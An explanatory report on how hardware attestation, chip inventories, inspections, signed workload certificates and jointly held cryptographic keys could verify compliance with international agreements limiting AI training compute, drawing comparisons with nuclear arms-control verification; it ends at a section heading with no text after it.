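# Hardware attestation in proposals for verifying international AI agreements

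## What attestation is and what an AI agreement would use it for

Hardware attestation is a technique in which a computer chip signs a statement about the software it is running, so that someone without access to the machine can check the statement. Cloud providers already offer it to customers who want evidence that a rented server runs only the program they sent. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed that rival states rely on it for a more demanding use, checking each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI.

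Suppose an agreement's only rule is that no one may train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation without agreed safety tests beforehand. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The largest training runs use thousands of AI chips (specialised data-centre processors) for months. The Prover is the state or company whose computing is under scrutiny and which wants to show that it complies. The Verifier is the state or international body that checks the Prover's claims.

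A forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one because both need the same kind of chips and buildings. They may differ only in code and data, which the Prover (the party being checked) least wants a rival to see. Both sides may still want the check, because states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Attestation is appealing because a chip could confirm one agreed fact about its work and disclose little else.

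Stan reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Udinmwen reports that in November their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how that will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these arrangements is a proposal to verify what the other side's chips compute.

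### How a chip shows what it is running

Attestation starts from a hardware root of trust, the part of a chip that must behave correctly for all the chip's other security claims to hold. It includes a secret key, which is required to produce its signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. The manufacturer issues a signed certificate that the public key belongs to one of its genuine chips.

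*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a commercial case, in which a developer proves that an AI agent ran a particular safety filter. The procedure between a Verifier and an AI chip, with the usual protection against replayed answers, would go as follows.

1. The chip computes a hash of the software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file: change one character of the software and the hash changes, and nobody can feasibly construct different software with the same hash. Engineers call this step measurement.
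2. The Verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip could not have predicted.
3. The chip signs the hash and the nonce together with its secret key and sends back the result. It can include a hash of an input and an output as well, which ties a particular result to that software.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, then the chip's certificate against the manufacturer's key, and so on up the chain to a key it already trusts.
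5. The Verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the software hash with a reference value, the hash of the software that both sides agreed on. If it has the source code, it can compute that value itself.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of this exchange on a software emulation of a security chip, with one register holding a stand-in for the model's fingerprint. The correct state with a fresh nonce passed. When the register held a different fingerprint, the signature was still valid but the fingerprint didn't match the reference value. An old answer replayed against a new nonce failed the freshness check, and so did an attempt to attach a forged result to a genuine signature. The experiment shows that the logic works, but because the chip was emulated, it doesn't show how well real hardware guards its key.

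Signing takes little time. On Amazon's cloud, Jin and colleagues produced a signed document in about a tenth of a second and checked it in five milliseconds. However, running the filter and the agent inside the protected environment slowed both by 25 to 38 per cent.

Attestation reports what software a chip is running. A related feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with system software signed by an approved party. An agreement would probably use both, with secure boot keeping the agreed monitoring software in place and attestation letting a distant Verifier check that it is there.

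*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives common names to the parties in such an exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued it as an informational document rather than a standard. In its terms, the chip is the Attester. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the chip measures and signs correctly. A Reference Value Provider, often the manufacturer again, supplies the hashes of acceptable software. A Verifier uses the endorsements and reference values to appraise the signed evidence, and a Relying Party acts on the result.

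In an AI agreement, the checking state could take the last two roles itself. The Endorser role is harder to fill, because the obvious candidate is a chip company subject to the laws of one of the two rivals. Birkholz and colleagues also observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so an organisation may trust devices on its own premises but not those that others own. A treaty Verifier would be checking devices that someone else owns, since the Prover owns the chip, the building and the power supply.

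### What a valid signature proves

A valid answer proves only that something holding a certified key signed this hash after the Verifier chose the nonce. Concluding that the Prover is complying requires further assumptions.

Attestation does not prove that the agreed software works as intended. Jin and colleagues could prove that a filter had run, but in their tests one filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe material. A developer could also search the filter's public code for ways around it. Monitoring software on an AI chip would have the same problem, because attestation would confirm that the program was running even if it was flawed.

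Attestation also assumes that the hardware works as its maker claims. Attackers who compromise the process that puts keys into chips can forge evidence at will, and a hidden function in the design could have the same effect. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation shifts trust to the vendor rather than removing the need for it. The record of commercial products is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

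The last assumption is that the Verifier challenges every chip. A chip it doesn't know about receives no nonce and signs nothing, and cryptography on the known chips can't reveal it.

### An early design for training runs

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) made an early, detailed technical proposal built around these limits. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit models the Prover as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rule if it gains by doing so and can still appear compliant.

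Under this design, each chip's firmware, the low-level software supplied by its maker, would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights then in memory, and keep a hash of it. The moments have to be random, or the Prover could swap in false weights just before each one. Attestation would show that the chip is running the logging firmware. The Prover separately keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Later the two sides check, without exposing the contents, that the transcript would have led to the logged weights. Once the Verifier has an authentic transcript, it can tell how much computation the run used and whether the rule applied. Shavit leaves parts of this unsolved, including a transcript check that a determined Prover cannot fool.

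Shavit did not expect attestation to hold on its own. Hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip, however, and an inspector could find the damage afterwards. The proposal therefore adds physical inspection of a random sample of chips, and the size of the sample follows from simple probability. Let *q* be the share of the Prover's chips that hold an incriminating log. The chance that *n* random inspections all miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so to catch the run with probability *p* the Verifier needs

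*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

*q* is the fraction of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, that chance over a 30-day window is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 per cent.

Shavit calculates that if a Prover has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the Verifier would need about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10²³ FLOP). A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require only about 770, because bigger runs leave traces on more chips. The calculation assumes that the Verifier knows how many chips exist, so the proposal also requires tracking chips from the factory onward.

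AI chips can also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish these from training. Until someone finds one, the Prover would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips it had agreed to have monitored.

### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues describe more generally what a Verifier must establish. They assume that the Prover first declares, in confidence, which large clusters of AI chips it has and what it used them for. The Verifier must then confirm four claims. If all four are true, no large-scale violation took place. The table applies these claims to the example rule, and its last column shows what features built into the chips could contribute.

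| Claim | A violation it would expose | Can attestation serve? |
|---|---|---|
| The Prover did the declared work as claimed (1.A) | The Prover reports a small training run but carried out a large one | Yes, through signed records of code, data and model |
| The declared work meets the rules (1.B) | The Prover openly reports a large run that skipped the safety tests | Yes, through signed test results |
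| Known data centres did nothing else (2.A) | Declared chips carried out a second, unreported run | Yes, if the chips cannot work without leaving a record |
| No hidden data centres exist (2.B) | The run took place on chips the Verifier does not know about | Not by reporting alone |

The evidence for the first three claims would be a workload certificate, a chip-signed record of which code, data and model produced a result. Baker and colleagues regard this as requiring a form of secure boot in which tampering at least leaves a detectable trace. Without it, the Prover could delete an inconvenient certificate or never produce it.

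Claim 1.B would also benefit from Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that run an agreed program on encrypted data without revealing the data to the machine's operator. Each side inspects the program in advance and releases its encrypted data only to that program on specified hardware. A signature then confirms that the result came from that program. Both sides need this secrecy. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a Prover who sees the questions beforehand can prepare a model to pass them.

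The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated something like this on a small scale. The parties inspected the code together, then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. Harack considers Confidential Computing good enough to start with for commercial models of low to medium sensitivity. But its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a great power, and Harack would not count on it to protect state secrets. This is a serious limitation for an agreement between the United States and China, because a great power would hold the chips.

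Claim 2.B needs a different kind of chip that either blocks forbidden work or slows down unless it regularly receives a signed permission. A hidden data centre full of such chips would be of little use to a violator. But the Verifier would first have to find the factories and any older clusters by other means, to be sure no unlocked chips were in circulation. A rational violator will cheat where detection is least likely, so excellent certificates for the first three claims add little if the fourth is weak.

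### Attestation among other methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, and sorts them by whose cooperation each requires. Five are national technical means, which a state can use without the other's consent: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are access-dependent: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Precedents for these include nuclear inspections. The last two are hardware-dependent and need rules about how manufacturers build chips.

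Chip location tracking would give every chip above a certain level of performance an identifier and a secure way to report its location. With chip-based reporting, firmware and drivers would detect a forbidden use, such as linking too many chips together, and send a notice. The nearest precedent that Wasil and colleagues found is a line of Nvidia graphics chips that could detect when their owners were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Attestation, though not itself one of the ten listed methods, would give a Verifier grounds to believe either kind of report. It would also support data-centre inspections, since inspectors probably could not identify an unauthorised training run without activity logs from the chips.

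Both hardware-dependent methods have weaknesses. A Prover might alter the chip or its firmware, falsify a location, or spread out a training run so that no group of chips crosses the threshold. The states that make advanced chips would have to agree on the design rules, and other governments may see a chip that reports on its owner as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. Much of the engineering is also unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

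Many chips already in use lack the necessary features. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting them or phasing them out gradually. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them, but noted that until then they limit how small a training run any such scheme can reliably detect.

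## Counting the chips and inspecting them: what nuclear verification offers

Attestation covers only unaltered chips that the Verifier knows about, so a verification team would start with an inventory of chips and a way to check it. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for more than fifty years, first with uranium and plutonium and later with missiles.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how much of that experience would carry over to AI. He considered only rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms in the chips themselves providing the evidence. The main difficulties he foresaw were secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. For each, he looked for a nuclear agreement that had faced something as bad or worse and had still worked. He concluded that the difficulties would shrink to that level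 if states made two preparations:

1. They would develop methods for checking chips that protect secrets, are secure and cost an acceptable amount.
2. They would set up an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly once the political will existed.

The first preparation includes most of the unsolved engineering. Baker's argument is therefore a reason to think that politics and price need not prevent an agreement if the engineering succeeds, but it doesn't show whether the engineering will succeed. He also concedes that states probably care less about AI security than they did about nuclear weapons, and so would accept only less costly verification.

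### The nuclear record

Baker reviewed three types of agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A series of treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and warheads, and the later ones allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Test bans rely mainly on sensors that detect distant explosions. The strongest widely used verification system for each type of agreement had no known major failure.

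This record is good but limited in places. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed, so nobody knows how reliably the other side would have caught it. There is better evidence for the sensor network, which detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear explosions.

Earlier IAEA inspections did much worse. Under its original agreements, known as comprehensive safeguards agreements, the agency mostly checked nuclear material at sites that states had declared. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements, and the agency did not notice. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to declared ones, and the programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Baker reports several explanations for the gap, including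 that negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites and thought states would refuse to let inspectors roam.

The discovery in Iraq led the IAEA's board to approve the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). A state that adopts an Additional Protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including workshops that make centrifuges but hold no nuclear material. It must also admit inspectors to places beyond its declared facilities. With some qualifications, inspectors can take samples almost anywhere in the country and test them for unexplained nuclear particles.

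Mayhew and colleagues distinguish between the correctness of a declaration (the listed items are where the state says they are) and its completeness (the state has left nothing off the list). The original nuclear safeguards were much better at checking correctness. An inventory of AI chips would need to be checked for both, and inspections of declared chips would mostly address correctness.

Additional Protocols have rarely been tested. Baker counts only one state, Iran, as having pursued nuclear weapons with a protocol in force, and Iran denies it. At three suspected sites there, inspectors found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The agency has also relied heavily on outside help. It has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In three, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies, and in the fourth, Iraq, it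 had special powers from the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate would probably need the same kind of help to find a secret data centre.

### Where the treaties stand now

Most of the US–Russian part of this system has since stopped working. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violating it. Mayhew and colleagues blame much of this on the parties' failure to fully use the commission meant to settle such disputes.

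New START, which capped long-range weapons and provided for on-site inspections, took effect in February 2011. The United States and Russia suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia suspended implementation of the whole treaty in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No legally binding limits now apply to the two arsenals, for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). President Trump called for a new and better treaty the day New START expired. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

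The multilateral systems have lasted better than the bilateral ones. The IAEA still conducts inspections, and much of the test-ban sensor network operates even though the comprehensive test ban has never entered into force. The bilateral history is good evidence that certain methods work while both sides want them to, but weaker evidence that two rival powers will continue to want them. China was also never a party to the US–Russian treaties.

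### What states have accepted before

States have given up a surprising amount of secrecy for nuclear verification. Nearly all of them told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear missiles and bombers. During New START inspections, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker infers that data-centre owners could also tolerate inspectors near sensitive equipment. This seems plausible for site visits and for disclosing locations. Testing a chip that holds a company's model is more intrusive, which is why his first preparation matters so much.

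Inspectors' legal powers grew step by step. IAEA inspections began with research reactors, expanded during the 1960s to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities, and covered undeclared ones only in the 1990s. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Some improvements to IAEA inspections needed only a majority vote, while others needed ratification by each state's legislature, which took years longer, and many states still have no Additional Protocol. Baker argues for flexible powers in the first AI agreement largely on the basis of this experience.

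### Accounting for chips

To show that chip accounting is feasible, Baker sketches a scheme that borrows mainly from nuclear practice, though he does not recommend it as policy. States would declare every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes them. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would regularly report its location. States would keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, stores, disposal sites or transit between them, so a large stock of chips anywhere else would itself be a violation.

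The table sets out the main ways to cheat and the checks that Baker proposes.

| Way to cheat | Proposed checks | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A chip factory makes more chips than it reports | Instruments on the machines, records of the factory's purchases, monitors at its exits | Monitors outside missile plants |
| An owner moves chips out of a declared site | Random requests to see particular chips, cameras | IAEA inventories, seals and cameras |
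| An owner hides extra chips inside a declared data centre | Counts in server rooms, checks of the floor plan, searches at exits during inspections | IAEA checks of facility designs |
| A state runs a secret data centre | Satellites, purchase records, informants, inspections of suspect sites | Intelligence tips and Additional Protocols |
| Someone tampers with a declared chip | Examination of a random sample, cameras, informants | Checks on IAEA seals and equipment |

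Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. At least two would detect chips on their way to a secret location, at least two more would detect them once there, and informants could reveal either. He counts three layers against tampering: inspections, cameras and informants. This second set looks less reassuring. A camera may show someone opening a server, but it won't show what they changed inside a chip, and it can't help if the chip was altered before the camera was installed, so much would depend on the inspections.

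The precedent for monitoring factories is also mixed. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. New START dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. The method also suits missiles better than chips, because the monitors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile.

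On the other hand, the chip industry has very few factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Uranium sources and nuclear facilities are much more dispersed.

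Someone would also need the authority to demand the inventory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares a data centre's hardware list with the itemised list of material that a nuclear facility sends to the IAEA. She considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no central body can compel AI companies to report. A treaty between two states could work without such a body. In a database of 33 arms-control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties to bilateral treaties supplied the inspectors themselves 95 per cent of the time.

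### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Shavit's sampling formula applies here too, with one addition: the probability *d* that an inspection recognises an altered chip. If a share *q* of the chips is altered, the chance that *n* random inspections find at least one is

1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ.

Suppose a Prover has altered 1 per cent of its chips and inspection never misses an alteration. Then inspecting 300 chips chosen at random finds at least one altered chip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This probability is almost the same whether the Prover has 100,000 chips or ten million, which is why sampling is attractive.

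Suppose the inspection recognises an altered chip only one time in ten. The probability of detection falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, and the Verifier would need roughly 3,000 inspections to raise it back to 95 per cent. These figures assume that each inspection has an independent chance of success. If the Prover has found an alteration that the test can never detect, *d* is zero and no number of inspections will reveal it.

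The sample must also be random. An operator who learns the selection early could swap chips or claim that the selected ones had just left the site. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period after delivery, as the IAEA does with some nuclear material. Inspectors would also arrive at short notice and watch the exits.

### What inspections would cost

Baker roughly compared the costs of verification for AI chips and nuclear energy. The IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker estimated that the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, fewer of them with cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could visit each one several times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total. He also estimated that interrupting work would cost about 0.006 per cent of world output for chips and 0.002 per cent for nuclear energy. The chip figure is deliberately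 pessimistic because it treats AI chips as producing all world output.

The IAEA figure has hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it at about 3,000 verification activities a year, across more than 1,300 facilities. Two of Baker's other inputs are out of date:

- **The number of data centres.** Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, and they think it is probably too low. Two visits a year to each would still fit within the IAEA's total. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. A single annual visit to each of those would take between three and ten times as many inspections as the IAEA makes.
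- **The size of a violation.** Baker assumed that a violator would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. One of his reference points was PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 that trained on about 6,000 chips for two months. With the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, inspectors would need about 4,650 perfect examinations for a 90 per cent chance of finding one of 10,000 altered chips. If 1,000 altered chips are enough for a violation, they would need about 46,500.

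Even the larger number is below the roughly 140,000 items that Baker estimates the IAEA examines each year. But looking for subtle tampering in a chip would presumably take much longer than checking a seal. The staff would also cost more. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Baker's conclusion that inspections are affordable still looks reasonable for large data centres, but it is harder to defend for smaller violations.

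### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can directly measure the material they monitor. They weigh containers of uranium, test the contents with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. Enriching uranium also releases distinctive particles, which can reveal a secret plant. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI.

By contrast, whether a chip complies depends on how its owner uses it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous.

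Periodic inspections also reveal less about the use of chips than about the use of plutonium. If a sealed container of plutonium is intact at two successive inspections, nobody has used the plutonium in between, but an AI chip can be in its rack, undamaged, at both inspections even if someone used it for a forbidden training run in the intervening months. Sealing the chip would prevent this but would also stop all legitimate use. Counting and inspecting chips can therefore establish where they are and, if the tests are good enough, that nobody has altered them. Evidence of how they were used has to come from another source, such as records that the chips sign.

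### Finding the chips that nobody declared

In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how verification changes as dangerous AI requires less computing. They divide the task into controlling the chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing chips that their owners have hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

The reasoning is that the other two tasks concern chips that someone already knows about. Inspectors monitor those chips individually, so lowering the limit on computing adds cost but doesn't make the method useless. As a last resort, states could cut the power to a monitored facility or halt chip production. Neither option helps with a hidden data centre, and the smaller the centre is, the weaker the signs that might reveal it.

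Many existing AI chips have not been traced to a facility or an owner. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has identified facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million that it attributes to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

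Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity.

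These figures are for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may well do better than the 10-megawatt figure, which comes from a single open-source analysis. The image classifier in that analysis found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

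The smaller sites matter because they could be large enough to break the lowest proposed limits on training. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Such a cluster is a tenth of the size that satellites reliably detect. The same cluster would take about 80 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a Verifier could be far more confident about enforcing the highest limit than the lowest.

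If states tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would mainly have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement began. Those chips would matter less as they aged, but better algorithms would reduce the number a violator needs, and nobody can say in advance which trend will be faster. A state that suspects a hidden site also has to be willing to demand an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to do so when a great power backed the suspect, and under a US–China agreement the suspect would be a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

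## Signing a record of what the chips did, and who holds the keys

Baker and colleagues would rely on signed workload certificates to find out what AI chips did between inspections. They call this the on-chip layer, because the Prover's own chips would do the recording, using security features the manufacturer built in. This layer would give a clearer view than any outside device, which can only infer what a chip is doing, but it also depends most heavily on hardware that one side may not trust.

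### From declaration to certificate

Secure boot would keep the agreed system software (firmware and operating system) on the AI chips and on the ordinary processors that direct them. Each job would then go through four steps:

1. The Prover loads the job and declares, in a fixed format, whether it is training or inference (running a finished model). It also declares where the model's weights and data will be in memory. The code needs no separate declaration, since the Prover has already loaded it.
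2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the data moving through the cluster. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their results, and the declared weights should show this pattern.
3. The software checks that the model, data and code meet the agreement's rules, perhaps by running a safety test. The Verifier could instead run the test through Confidential Computing, or later on a separate cluster that both sides trust.
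4. The chip signs a certificate of the result.

Checking the declaration is the hard part, because a dishonest Prover could generate training data inside the cluster or hide a model's weights in harmless-looking output. The software therefore can't assume that whatever enters is the data and whatever leaves is the model. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Existing open-source software produces only a limited version of such certificates.

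A Prover could also connect compliant chips to chips that lack the agreed software, and use the latter for unrecorded work. To prevent this, each chip could require the others in its cluster to present a credential signed by the Verifier. The agreed software must also stay in place between checks. One safeguard would be a permanent counter that advances whenever a chip runs without properly signed firmware.

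### Checking that no certificate is missing

To expose a certificate that the Prover withheld, Baker and colleagues propose four methods, which a Verifier could combine:

- Secure counters: each chip keeps a tally of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change, and sends the Verifier a signed copy on request.
- Continuous memory: each chip keeps its certificates in memory that needs constant power. The software also logs the time since the chip last started, which would reveal a restart that erased them.
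- Compute accounting: each certificate states how much chip time the job used, and the Verifier compares the sum with the time available.
- Offline licensing: a chip limits its own performance unless it regularly receives a signed permission, which it gets only after handing over its certificates.

Suppose a Prover has 10,000 declared chips and says that all of them ran continuously for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover 6.9 million, the gap of 300,000 equals about 417 chips running for the full 30 days, or the whole cluster running for 30 hours.

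The gap may have an innocent explanation, since chips break down, sit idle between jobs and go offline for maintenance, and a job that crashes may leave no certificate. But it could also be a hidden training run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the rate assumed earlier for an Nvidia H100, the gap amounts to about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's training run. A Prover can save a half-trained model and resume later, so if the gap recurred every month, a hidden run could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in the third month and reach 10²⁵ in almost two years. The gap the Verifier can tolerate therefore depends on the limit it is checking.

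The Verifier would next ask which chips account for the gap and when it occurred. Scattered hours that match repair records would be reassuring. If the same 417 chips produced no certificates all month, inspectors would want to examine them and compare their counters, start-up times and electricity use. If the findings remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest requesting clarification, then conducting focused investigations, and then making more intrusive checks or temporarily pausing the cluster.

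Accounting requires an accurate chip count and a safeguard against overclocking, in which the Prover runs chips above their rated speed and gets more work out of each recorded hour.

### Four keys

The scheme depends on four cryptographic keys, and each offers a dishonest holder different opportunities.

| Key | Purpose | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's signing key | Signs one chip's certificates | Sign false certificates in that chip's name |
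| Maker's key | Vouches that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip | Vouch for a fake chip, such as a software imitation that signs anything |
| Firmware key | Approves the system software that a chip will accept | Approve software that omits forbidden work, copies the Prover's secrets or disables chips |
| Licence key | Signs permissions for offline licensing | License forbidden work, or stop a rival's chips by withholding permission |

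A stolen signing key compromises one chip, but the other three keys may each cover a manufacturer's entire output. A state planning a large violation would therefore do better to enlist the manufacturer than to attack chips one at a time.

Ideally, a chip's signing key exists only on that chip. Baker and colleagues require that the Prover be unable to read or overwrite the key without leaving evidence. But a manufacturer that generates these keys could keep copies and forge certificates for every chip it has sold. Baker and colleagues therefore list secure key generation as a challenge when one side distrusts the chip's designer.

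### Who could hold the other keys

A chip's vendor normally approves its firmware, so the risk in a US–China agreement depends on who made the chips. The operator of a Chinese data centre with Nvidia chips would have to trust an American company not to approve software that spies on it. If the chips came from Huawei, the United States would worry about software that under-reports what they did.

Baker and colleagues suggest transferring firmware approval to the Verifier and revoking the vendor's key, so that chips no longer accept software the vendor signs. Cryptographic systems commonly support revocation, which also keeps a stolen key from creating a permanent weakness. The transfer protects the Verifier from under-reporting, but the Prover's chips would then run whatever software its rival approved. Requiring signatures from both the Prover and the Verifier would protect both sides, if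 each can inspect the software first.

The Prover could hold the licensing key under observation. Baker and colleagues describe a small, known set of the Prover's own chips that would issue all licences while the Verifier monitored every communication with them. The Verifier would see each licence but could not refuse one. A hidden data centre would have to request licences where the Verifier could see the requests, or lose the use of its chips. Sabotaging the issuing chips could still cut off the Prover's supply of licences, so the Prover would keep backups in highly secure places.

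An international body could hold the keys instead, but both states would then depend on its staff, and a thief would have a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a licence key. His design builds the matching public key permanently into the chip's circuits. This prevents later misconfiguration, but presumably means nobody could replace a compromised key in chips already made. He suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage.

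### Rules for joint approval

The most detailed plans for joint control are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which are proposed security processors in sealed enclosures fitted to AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the basic mechanism: the processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines what *k* should be.

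Aarne and Petrie start with unanimity among a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs. Any approver can veto a change, which protects each of them from rules written against it. But unanimity slows rule-making, and the approver most tolerant of risk effectively decides how strict the rules are. Supermajority voting is quicker but lets a coalition target one state. If a change needs seven of ten votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds at least four. They expect major states to insist on a veto.

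Each update would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current update would lock, so nobody could keep running old rules. But a state that approves updates could refuse to sign any until it got concessions. This would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, since it could then disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules when negotiations stall.

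It is hard to choose what fraction of the approvers must sign. If one signature is enough, a state can publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could attest which version they are running, but the state might claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, though nobody has worked out the details. With only two approvers there is no middle option, because requiring one signature permits secret extensions and requiring both lets either state make all the chips lock by refusing to sign.

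A lapse would do less damage if chips whose rules expired reverted to a restrictive baseline that still allowed small computations and perhaps the use of models already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie concede that early versions of the technology could probably not support this. Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Owners would have nothing to fear from updates, but the parties could not respond to a newly discovered danger or force anyone to install a security fix.

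### The off-switch objection

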